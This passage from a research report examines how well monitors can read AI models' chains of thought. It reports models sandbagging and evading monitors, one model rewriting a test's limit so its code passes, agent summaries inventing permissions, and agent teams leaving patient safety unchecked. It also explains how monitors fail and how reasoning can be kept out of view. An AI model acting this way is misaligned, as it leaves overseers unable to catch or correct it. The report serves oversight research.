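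Keeping only the questions with large observed effects doesn't solve this. Some of those effects are large by luck, and if the testers grade the monitor on the same lucky runs, they expect it to find influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues therefore split the runs:

1. Assign 18 of the 30 runs on each side at random to selection, and the other 12 to scoring.
2. In the selection runs, let p be the rate of the target behaviour with the intervention and q the rate without it. Keep the question only if p − q is more than 1.96 times its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance.
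3. Grade the monitor on the scoring runs alone, and drop the question if the effect is zero or negative there.
4. Report no score if fewer than 10% of the questions survive.

With 18 runs on each side, a hint that raises how often an answer is given from 30% to 60% passes this filter only if the observed difference is at least about 31 percentage points. The filter would therefore reject the hint roughly half the time, even though a 30-point effect is large.

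The new filter overturned one of the original findings. Late in one reinforcement learning run, the sandbagging score had fallen, which seemed to suggest that the model had learned to hide what it was doing. When Guan and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that many of the late wrong answers were on questions where the threat of deletion had little effect, and often weren't the wrong answer that the prompt had suggested. The monitor had been penalized for missing sandbagging that wasn't there. The apparent decline disappears under the new filter, but too few questions remain from about step 600 onwards to give a score, so these runs can't show whether a monitor would still have caught real sandbagging at that stage.

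The difficulty will recur as models behave better, because rare misbehavior leaves little for a monitor to detect. OpenAI's answer is to fall back on tests of ordinary reasoning, but it says that how well these tests predict real failures is an open question.

### What happened when others used the tests

Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, ran the public tests on its model Beam in November 2026. It compared Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, using the same frontier model to monitor both. It matched the two by output length because longer outputs are often easier to monitor.

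The two models did about equally well on the process tests. When the prompt said that an authority figure endorsed a planted answer, Beam scored about 0.90 and GLM-5.3-Flash between 0.5 and 0.6. Both scored low when the test was whether they had changed an ethical judgement to agree with the user. OpenAI's models had the same weakness on Scruples, so it doesn't seem specific to one company's training. The monitor detected Beam's sandbagging with high accuracy. GLM-5.3-Flash got no score because the prompts hadn't made it sandbag often enough, so this test can't show which of the two hides sandbagging better.

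The August critique documented how few questions the filter can leave. It gave hints to three small reasoning models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) on questions from AIME (a mathematics competition), GPQA and MATH (a collection of mathematics problems). It then repeated the filtering 100 times on resampled runs to measure how much the surviving set depended on chance.

| Questions | Number | Average share that survived | Questions that survived every time |
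|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 90 | 19–24% | 7–15 |
| GPQA | 445 | 16–17% | 24–31 |
| MATH | 500 | 3–5% | 2–6 |

On MATH, the averages fall below the 10% threshold, so there would be no score. On AIME, a score may be based on about 20 questions, and many of those would drop out if the testers sampled the model again.

The questions that survive filtering also differ from model to model. Two models' "AIME scores" can therefore come from different AIME questions, and one set may be easier to monitor than the other. Reflection AI filtered each model's questions separately, so its comparison has the same problem. A difference as large as the one on deference is probably real, but small differences between models mean little. A stronger hint would leave more questions to score, but a hint that strongly affects one model may hardly affect another. The critics tested only small models, and the share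 of questions that survive could be higher or lower for frontier models.

They also found that some of the "impossible" coding tasks are possible. OpenAI's method sets the length limit by dividing the length of a reference solution by a random factor, usually between 5 and 15. This assumes that the reference solution is close to the shortest possible. One reference solution was 1,317 characters long, mostly because its author had built a general routine for finding the smallest numbers in a list. The resulting limit was 96 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash met it with a correct program of 93.

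Other limits were so extreme that the model treated them as typing errors. Given a limit of 20 characters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash concluded that the user couldn't have meant it, changed the limit in the test file to 2,000, and wrote a working program that met the new limit. The critics leaned towards calling this cheating, but without much confidence. A careful programmer would have asked the user, but the task gave the model no way to do that.

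DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed every test in 72 of 750 runs, and the critics read all 72. In the version with a running-time limit and an instruction not to modify the tests, all 14 passing runs were honest solutions. The official scoring counts those 14 as cheating, so a monitor that correctly cleared them would get zero for recall. On the tasks with length limits, the monitor's score rose by about 17 percentage points when the critics counted only unjustified hacks as cheating.

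This flaw is serious because these tasks come from the type of test that the critics consider most relevant to safety. It can also get worse as models improve, since a model that is better at programming will find more of the honest solutions that the testers thought didn't exist. It could then appear harder to monitor simply because it cheats less than the test assumes.

### Easy tests, hard tests and different readers

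Even when a test is perfectly labelled, a monitor's score applies only to that test's level of difficulty. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* reports that current language models have saturated existing monitoring benchmarks, and that having a model read the reasoning is often enough for simple detection tasks. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks focused on reasoning that omits or misrepresents what drove the model's behaviour. Both human reviewers and frontier models with carefully optimised instructions often did no better than chance on these tasks. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

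An average over many tasks can also hide how much each task depends on written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues proposed four levels of dependence, measured monitoring separately at the lowest three, and found failures at each. A good average therefore doesn't show that a monitor is safe to rely on at any particular level.

The choice of monitor also has a large effect. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 annotated cases. Performance varied widely, with a consistent trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. The researchers also assembled 153,581 training examples and trained a small model to be a better monitor. It got better at detecting the kinds of misbehaviour it had trained on, but the improvement carried over poorly to specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, as the invented billing agent did with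 its table of three dates.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead measures whether a person could follow the reasoning. If a person could, a good automated monitor should be able to as well, so the measure gives a lower bound on monitorability. The paper proposes it as an early warning that reasoning is becoming illegible or is no longer being written out. It doesn't test faithfulness, so it wouldn't catch a model that plans a safe answer and then gives a harmful one.

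Outsiders can't yet directly compare the leading developers' results. Davies and Bearman want each company to disclose four things: how natural its models' reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning adds to detection. They audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none disclosed all four.

The August critics would prefer tests built from real cases of models misbehaving, which AI companies have presumably collected in large numbers. They doubt the companies will share these transcripts, because they contain intellectual property and publishing them would be bad for business. As a fallback, the critics suggest a public database where researchers submit transcripts they come across, though someone would have to check that each one is labeled correctly.

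## Do more capable models become harder to monitor?

More capable models seem to become harder to monitor, at least when monitors rely on written reasoning. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI reported at the same time that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Monitorability tests can reveal a drop like this but not its cause, so developers and evaluators track two abilities that could produce one. The first, no-CoT capability, is how hard a task a model can complete without writing a chain of thought (CoT). The second, CoT controllability, is how well a model can follow instructions about what its CoT may contain.

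### How the two abilities weaken monitoring

In the billing run, a model with greater no-CoT capability might spot the shortcut without writing out any reasoning, then add the table. A model with greater control over its chain of thought might write out most of its work but omit the shortcut.

In the terms that Korbak and colleagues use, no-CoT capability erodes necessity and controllability threatens propensity. A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Let n be the share of bad runs in which the model can't succeed without writing something incriminating. Let v be the share of the other bad runs in which it writes something incriminating anyway. The share of bad runs that leave evidence in the chain of thought is then:

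E = n + (1 − n) × v

Suppose n is 60% and v is 50%, so that E, the share of bad runs that leave evidence, is 80%. If the model gets better at doing tasks without a chain of thought and n falls to 30%, E falls to 65%. If the model also becomes able to keep incriminating text out of its reasoning and v falls to 10%, E falls to 37%. That drop in v lowers E by 28 percentage points, but it would have lowered E by only 16 if n were still 60%, so a model's control over its chain of thought reduces E more when fewer tasks require written reasoning.

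A model may have both abilities and never use them to hide anything. But developers can't count on that, because they monitor models partly in case training has failed to make them behave well.

Researchers often express no-CoT capability as a time horizon. They estimate how long people take to solve each problem, make the model answer without written reasoning, and find the problem length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. The model itself may answer in seconds. Gould, Ward and colleagues measured this with over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, puzzles, causality and strategic reasoning. The breadth is useful because a model that can do competition maths without writing out its reasoning may still need to write out a plan for deceiving somebody.

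### A reassuring result in March 2026

CoT-Control, a public test of controllability from March 2026, contains over 13,000 tasks, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Each task combines a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, add a given word to every sentence, or avoid certain keywords. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, the researchers' own summary, gives the example of reasoning about genetics without writing "chromosome". The score is the share of reasoning traces that comply with the instruction.

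The researchers tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models generally understood the instructions. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, but kept breaking it. They had much more control over their final outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 61.9% of its final outputs but only 2.7% of its chains of thought.

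Larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off. Control fell when models reasoned for longer, and it fell more than tenfold during the reinforcement learning of one small open-weight model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised control only slightly. An automated search found prompts that elicited more control, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction.

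OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time. But the researchers didn't know why control was low, or whether it would stay low in more capable models. They acknowledged that following a formatting rule is only a rough proxy for hiding a harmful plan, so they presented the test as an early warning. OpenAI promised to publish scores for its future frontier models, and within six months the scores had risen sharply.

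### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, compares traces of similar length. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three question sets OpenAI reported and all eight types of instruction.

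A rough calculation shows why length matters so much. Suppose each of these traces contains 50 sentences, and the model is equally likely to slip in any of them. A success rate of 1.7% then means the model slips in about 8% of sentences, while 16.1% means just under 4% and 60.9% means about 1%. Even if it slipped in only about 1% of sentences, the model would get through 500 sentences without a slip less than 1% of the time. Comparing traces of equal length is fair, but it understates the practical change because Astra also tends to write shorter traces, which are easier to control.

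In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra had to answer a trivia question while thinking about something else. It filled its chain of thought with a description of a quiet room and still answered correctly. The question required recall and hardly any reasoning, so the example is weak evidence that a model could keep complicated plans out of its chain of thought.

OpenAI also ran its standard monitorability tests, scored with g-mean², and adversarial tests in which it pushed Astra to evade monitors. The results depended on what the monitor had access to.

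| What the monitor saw | Standard tests, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Astra was less monitorable at most lengths, with a smaller gap on long traces | Astra was much better than Sol at evading the monitor |
| Actions and outputs only | Astra was more monitorable | Monitors detected sabotage much better than with reasoning alone |
| Both | Astra was generally less monitorable | Dedicated monitors caught nearly all sabotage, but the production monitor often missed deliberate underperformance |

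In the standard tests, most of the drop in CoT-only monitorability came from Astra writing less. Its chain of thought was more often empty or nearly empty, and its short traces often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. On three tests, including the impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closed when both models wrote at length. An operator might therefore recover some of the lost monitorability by running Astra at a higher reasoning effort.

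The gap remained even for long traces on two tests, one about destructive actions and the other about health questions that included the patient's opinion. The change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Hint experiments detect this kind of unfaithfulness.

Astra's better action-only score was only partly a real improvement. On the health questions, its final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often. But on one sabotage test, Astra scored better because it hid the violation less skilfully than Sol, and on the impossible coding tasks, Sol scored worse because the monitor wrongly flagged its honest runs. The higher average is therefore poor evidence that actions in general are becoming easier to monitor.

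In the adversarial tests, full-context monitoring remained effective when the actions themselves were incriminating. When Astra had to sabotage simulated versions of OpenAI's own services, it almost never succeeded against a dedicated full-context monitor. In a test of escaping a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach, no attempt got past the full-context monitor. In a third test, just telling Astra about a CoT-only monitor substantially lowered that monitor's recall from 100%, but a full-context monitor still caught every successful attack.

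A monitor built to flag anything suspicious in one test would be too sensitive for most operators to use on ordinary traffic. OpenAI's production system ranks alerts by urgency, and only the top rank pages the security team. In the sabotage test, Astra sometimes avoided triggering a top-rank alert. In those cases, the monitor might have had the evidence, and even raised a lower-ranked alert, without anyone acting in time.

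Sandbagging was a more serious weakness. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra and Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to underperform. When they were also told to avoid detection, a CoT-only monitor designed to detect sandbagging caught less than 11% of Astra's cases but nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of the production monitor, which also had the rest of the transcript, caught almost none from either model. Sol's traces evidently contained evidence that the production monitor failed to use, while Astra's mostly lacked it. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

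Astra can manipulate a monitorability test, which also affects how far anyone can trust the scores. When OpenAI told it to be less monitorable, the monitor caught fewer of its hacks. Telling it to be more monitorable didn't help the monitor catch more.

However, Astra couldn't hide reasoning that it had to write down. OpenAI told it to work secretly on maths problems during a programming task. The problems took it between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve, and a full-context monitor detected the extra work every time. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that don't require a chain of thought.

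That inference goes beyond what the test showed. The monitor was set up to look for irrelevant maths, and any such maths exposed the agent. A harmful plan can involve a lot of legitimate-looking work, such as reading documentation or checking how a system is set up. An agent could write all of that openly and leave out only its purpose, much as the models in Bürger and colleagues' medical example left out the patient's age.

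OpenAI justified the release partly by arguing that Astra behaves better than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But behaviour is flagged only if someone or something notices it, so a model that is harder to monitor could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Tests that directly check what the model did are more convincing evidence of how well it behaves.

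### What the AI Security Institute found

AISI had warned about this before Astra's release. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis, and predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. Oversight was still working fairly well at the time. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor wrote that when AIs deliberately do bad things, "they can usually be caught". In December, AISI published the results of tests it had run since May in a technical report and a summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026).

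AISI tested how well models solve competition maths problems without writing out their reasoning (no-CoT capability). Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings. None of the models AISI had tested earlier could solve problems that would take longer than about 6 minutes.

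AISI's September figures, which OpenAI included in the system card, were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. Sol's result is consistent with the 6-minute figure, which is the upper limit for all the earlier models. Astra's estimate rose by about nine minutes between the two reports. Either way, Astra's horizon is roughly seven to nine times the figure it is compared with.

The size of the jump is uncertain because Astra's training data may have contained some of the test problems, so it might have remembered answers that it couldn't have worked out. AISI gave this warning with its September estimate. The higher December figure doesn't remove the doubt, since such contamination would inflate a repeat measurement too. OpenAI's tests at least support the direction of the change, because Astra could do many more tasks without reasoning than earlier models, including tasks that required an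 immediate numerical answer.

In AISI's September controllability tests, Astra followed the constraint on its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI also found a large increase, from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, though it used a different test and its figures cover only one range of trace lengths. By December AISI had found that recent models were generally better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though 凤凰网 reports that they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. A monitor may need only one slip to detect that content, so it still has a good chance on long runs. All the models in these tests were explicitly told to control their reasoning, so the results don't show how often a model would do so unprompted.

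Astra's reasoning is also somewhat harder to read than Sol's. AISI found it more compressed and more likely to contain phrases with no clear meaning, though readers could generally follow it. That test used single prompts, and AISI had preliminary evidence that reasoning may become harder to read in the later steps of a long task.

In AISI's simulated sandbox tests, recent models got past an action-only monitor more often than earlier ones, although the monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions. Astra's action-only score improved in OpenAI's standard tests, but OpenAI wasn't pushing the model to evade anything in those tests.

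METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that models with longer time horizons were better both at monitoring and at completing side tasks unnoticed. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio between their time horizons seemed to predict how often the agent succeeded. A developer can therefore use a strong model to monitor a weaker one, but it has no stronger model to monitor its most capable one.

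In the same study, access to GPT-5's written reasoning raised the rate at which monitors caught the model by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors caught Claude very often even without the summaries.

### Why did monitorability fall?

If greater capability caused the drop, every developer will face the same problem as its models improve. If a decision about Astra's design or training caused it, OpenAI may be able to reverse it.

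OpenAI's researchers mostly attribute the drop to greater capability. Tomek Korbak, who was then investigating the question at OpenAI, attributed it to a "jump in intelligence" and said that control over the chain of thought was strongly correlated with how well models perform without one, across a few generations of models. That correlation is weak evidence on its own, because anything else that changed steadily over so few generations would show a similar correlation.

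In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) provided a more specific link. The researchers found that no-CoT reasoning improves as the perplexity of the base model falls. A base model is a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts the next token:

perplexity = exp(−average ln p)

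Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Much human writing states a result without showing the steps behind it. A model that predicts such text well has probably learned to do some of those steps internally, which would explain the link between perplexity and no-CoT capability.

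draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence of the same strong correlation and urged all frontier developers to publish their own figures. This is the best support for the capability explanation, because lowering perplexity is the main aim of a model's initial training.

The capability explanation is less convincing about the size of the change. With Astra, the horizon rose from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, about three doublings in one generation. A critic of OpenAI's account estimated from the trend that Astra's general ability should have put it at 5 to 9 minutes. That estimate is a judgement, and contamination could account for part of the excess. Still, a capability explanation should predict the size of the rise as well as its direction. A better test would be whether Astra's horizon is close to what its perplexity predicts.

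The rise in control is also hard to explain by capability alone. In the March study, larger models had only slightly more control, and reinforcement learning reduced it. But OpenAI found that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. Either the same training affects more capable models differently, or something about the training changed.

**Recurrent depth.** Around the time of Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, a design also called a looped transformer. Such a model passes its internal numbers through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token, which is a form of latent reasoning. If a model with 80 layers runs 60 of them twice, it can take up to about 140 sequential steps per token instead of about 80, and none of the extra steps appear in the text.

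The report alarmed many AI safety researchers, some of whom thought OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the system card, OpenAI said it was quite confident that architectural changes did not account for the increase in control.

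Those statements rule out the worst fears about recurrent depth, but not every concern. The system card's statement is about control, whereas extra internal steps would probably mainly increase no-CoT capability. The lifecycle study found that some architectural changes do increase it. Pachocki's comparison is with GPT-4, a model from 2023, so it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than Sol. Even a doubling in depth could explain an eightfold rise in the time horizon, because human minutes don't correspond neatly to layers and a few more steps could bring a whole class of problems within reach.

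Recurrent depth probably contributed somewhat to Astra's no-CoT capability, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. It doesn't explain the rise in control well. The larger worry is that a developer could increase the number of passes. The illustrative model's limit would rise to about 620 steps per token if it made ten passes through those 60 layers instead of two.

Grading the chain of thought directly during training could teach a model to control what it writes there. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra faced no significant pressure of this kind. It had accidentally graded the reasoning of several earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear reduction in the affected models' monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Accidental grading is therefore unlikely to explain any drop in Astra's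 monitorability, unless OpenAI has missed another case.

Indirect pressure is more plausible, and Pachocki has described how it could arise. Developers now train reasoning models in more complex environments, where the models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so it is less clear which text is graded in training and which isn't. A model that practises writing messages for a particular reader might apply that skill to its chain of thought.

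This would explain the reversal between March and September. The OLMo model that lost control during reinforcement learning was training on maths, as its name indicates, and maths gives a model little practice in writing for a reader. Astra's training presumably included far more communication. The two models differ greatly, so comparing them can only suggest a cause. OpenAI could test the idea by training copies of one model with and without supervised messages and measuring control in each.

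**Model-written training data.** The lifecycle study also found that model-generated data can increase models' control over their reasoning. A model trained on text in which earlier models followed instructions about their reasoning may learn to do the same. Public discussion of chain-of-thought monitoring could also teach models that developers read what they write. This matters because Astra became less monitorable in one test as soon as it learned about the monitor, without being told to hide anything. But the finding doesn't show how much such data increased Astra's control, and it does little to explain why Astra can solve harder maths problems without writing out its working.

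The two abilities seem to have partly separate causes. In OpenAI's lifecycle study, lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved no-CoT reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control. AISI also found that control increased across recent models, which suggests causes that several developers share, but no model it had tested before Astra showed a similar leap in no-CoT capability. Something specific to Astra, or its exposure to the test problems, probably added to the general trend.

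OpenAI's researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale the models up. Pachocki has also written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Developers can avoid some causes of rising no-CoT capability by choosing an architecture with fewer internal steps and changing what they reward or which model-written text they use. But better prediction also raises no-CoT capability, and developers can't easily give it up, so that capability will probably keep rising even if they avoid every other cause.

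## What changes when reasoning is spread across many agents?

GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor partly because it wrote less. In a network, a monitor can miss a mistake even when every agent writes out its reasoning, as the mistimed invoices in the billing case showed. The mistake becomes even harder to trace when agents summarise each other's work.

Suppose a company asks three agents to free up storage. The first looks for customer archives the company no longer needs. It opens a retention list, notes in its chain of thought that the list dates from March and may be out of date, and copies it into a report with the remark "March version, confirm before use". The second agent condenses a dozen such reports into one page, which includes the line "Archives 12–40: no longer needed". The third reads that page, checks that the archives exist, and deletes them, including archive 31, which the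 legal department had put on hold in September for a court case.

A CoT-only monitor on the third agent would see a short, faithful and legible trace with nothing wrong in it. A full-context monitor would also see the deletion, which matches the agent's instructions. In the second agent's transcript, leaving out the first agent's doubt looks like ordinary editing. The first agent's transcript contains the doubt, but that agent deleted nothing. To catch the mistake, a monitor has to connect the doubt to the third agent's command, but the only text linking the first agent to the third leaves the doubt out.

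Collecting all the transcripts in one place would sometimes help, but not always. If the first agent hadn't noticed the date, for example, the monitor would have needed the legal department's current list, which no agent had opened. Human approval might not help either. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) warn in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that approval screens can show each agent's tool calls without the full chain. But they used generative AI to draw up their list of threats, and the list doesn't show how often this happens.

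### What handoffs lose

The archive case depends on a handoff, the text, usually short, that one agent writes to pass its work to another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar case in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. A reviewer model with the full record correctly identified a blocker, such as missing security approval for sending a document outside the company. A second model call wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action based only on that handoff. In one example, the handoff mentioned the approval but called it a formality. The model choosing the action acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

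When the researchers passed the blocker on unchanged, the last model never chose a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of handoffs no longer described the blocker as binding, and the last model chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Handoffs that left the problem for somebody else to resolve weakened the blocker less often (76.7%), but the last model chose a forbidden action more often (60.8%).

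The final action can be acceptable even when the handoff before it was faulty. In one set of mostly damaged handoffs, telling the last model to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs still did not describe the blocker as binding. A monitor that checked only actions would have found almost nothing wrong, and another agent could have acted on the same handoff without checking for authorisation. Restoring the full description of the blocker cut forbidden actions to zero.

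These figures show how badly handoffs can fail, but they don't measure how often that happens. The tasks were synthetic, and the last model was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats alone.

Handoffs between agents preserve facts better than restrictions on sharing them. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) scored how well each survived, from 0 (lost) to 1 (intact). Restrictions such as "for the scheduler only" scored about 0.80 in open-ended summaries and about 0.57 under a 25-word limit, while the facts stayed almost intact. Models leaked sensitive information in 38–73% of cases when restrictions were vague, such as "use discretion", and in under 15% when they were explicit. A single agent with direct access to the original restrictions also leaked information, so handoffs aren't the only cause.

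Summaries can also add permissions that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied agents that summarise their own history for a successor. Chu confirmed unsupported authorisations in 0.1% of summaries from one open-weight model and 1.3% from another. In a network with 10,000 handoffs a day, those rates would mean 10 to 130 summaries with invented permissions each day.

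Context can also be lost when an orchestrator delegates work. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the orchestrator had a required detail but never passed it to any sub-agent in 29 of 292 software builds. This count is a lower bound on such losses. A monitor could detect them by comparing the orchestrator's transcript with the sub-agents' instructions, but not from the sub-agents' transcripts alone.

Much of the loss comes from summarising summaries. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, put agents in 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one set-up, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In a second, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. With all six models, the chain learned less than the single agent, and 19–48% of what a model gained from its full history was lost in the notes.

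Liu then let each writer consult the record of every earlier round, but kept the 300-character limit on what they wrote. This recovered 70–82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest, so repeated compression did more damage than the length limit. An operator who has a model condense the agents' own summaries for review will probably lose information in the same way. Writing each review from the original transcripts would be better.

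### When checking is nobody's job

A team can also fail through something that no single agent in it does. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, on the same jobs. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

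Those goals conflict. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost per test patient to at least $1,445. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and the teams sacrificed safety more often.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general capability or from a good result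 on one task.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher once the analysis accounted for these behaviours. Srinivasan and colleagues call the mechanism diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents kept to their assigned parts and ignored, excused or passed on problems elsewhere. The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

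A monitor that reads one transcript at a time would struggle to catch this failure. A coding agent that finishes its assigned module has done nothing suspicious, and the failure shows only when a reader establishes that none of the nine agents ran the whole program. The model that read the transcripts could do this, but unlike a live monitor, it worked after the runs had finished and knew how each program had performed.

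Letting agents chat as a group or review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write safety requirements for the whole system and appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. With this remedy, teams of every model matched the single agent on the sepsis task, and all but the Opus 4.6 teams came close on the recommender. The safety lead mostly restored testing and fixing, while the requirements seem to have made the coders more cautious.

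A safety lead should also make monitoring easier, because a monitor would know which transcript to check for a test of the whole system and could raise an alert if the test was missing. The study covers only Claude models, and mainly tasks with two goals that can't both be met, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work.

### Counting the links

In a network where any agent can contact any other, each of n agents has n − 1 possible partners. Counting each pair once gives:

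possible links = n(n − 1) / 2

Ten agents have 45 possible links, and 1,200 agents have 719,400. In a hub design, every agent communicates only with a central one, so n agents have n − 1 links, or 1,199 for 1,200 agents. The operator can then record every message at the hub. But information from one sub-agent reaches another through two handoffs instead of one, and some may be lost at each.

Most possible links between agents go unused. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. That is roughly one for every ten possible pairs of agents. But it's not clear in advance which links matter, and a monitor has to follow chains as well as pairs. The archive mistake needed three agents in a particular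 order. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)(n − 2) ordered sequences of three, which is 720 for ten agents and about 1.7 billion for 1,200. A monitor can't check them all, so it has to follow the messages that agents actually sent, which requires a record of them.

A diagram of the official links between agents can be misleading. The nine-agent teams in *Aligning AI Teams* had a hub design with eight links, but all nine agents shared a workspace, so any of the 36 possible pairs could influence each other through its files. One agent's transcript contains a command that writes a file, and another's contains a command that reads it, perhaps hours later. Neither command is labelled as a message, so somebody has to match file names and times across transcripts to discover that the two agents communicated. An operator who logs only the official messaging tool will miss these exchanges. OpenAI had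 enabled messaging for only some of its agents and meant most of them to stay isolated from one another.

### Agents from different companies

Even a complete record may be split between companies. Suppose the first agent in the archive case belongs to a supplier. The supplier's monitor could read the agent's doubt about the date but would never see the deletion. The customer's monitor would see the deletion and the supplier's finished report, but not the reasoning behind it. The customer might get a summary of that reasoning, but the summary could omit the doubt, as the second agent did. The supplier may not have the raw reasoning either, since some model developers expose only summaries of it, as in METR's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

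*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. With each step, any single organisation has fewer of the controls. Shared rules could require each company to keep raw transcripts and release them after an incident, but nobody can impose such a rule on the open internet.

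### Shorthand

Agents that exchange many messages may also stop writing them in ordinary language. Every token costs money and takes time, so any process that rewards short, successful messages favours abbreviations. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (Pei, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a deliberate version of this process. Models invented compact symbolic languages, which were tested on new problems. The languages that gave correct answers in few tokens were kept, and the models refined them over several generations. Using the resulting languages, models generated a sixth to a third as many tokens as with a standard chain of thought and maintained their accuracy.

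Each of these languages came with a written card defining its symbols and rules, so a monitor with the card would have a good chance of following the language. Shorthand that agents develop during a job would have no such card. A monitor that joined late, or read only one transcript, could miss the message in which two agents agreed on what an abbreviation meant.

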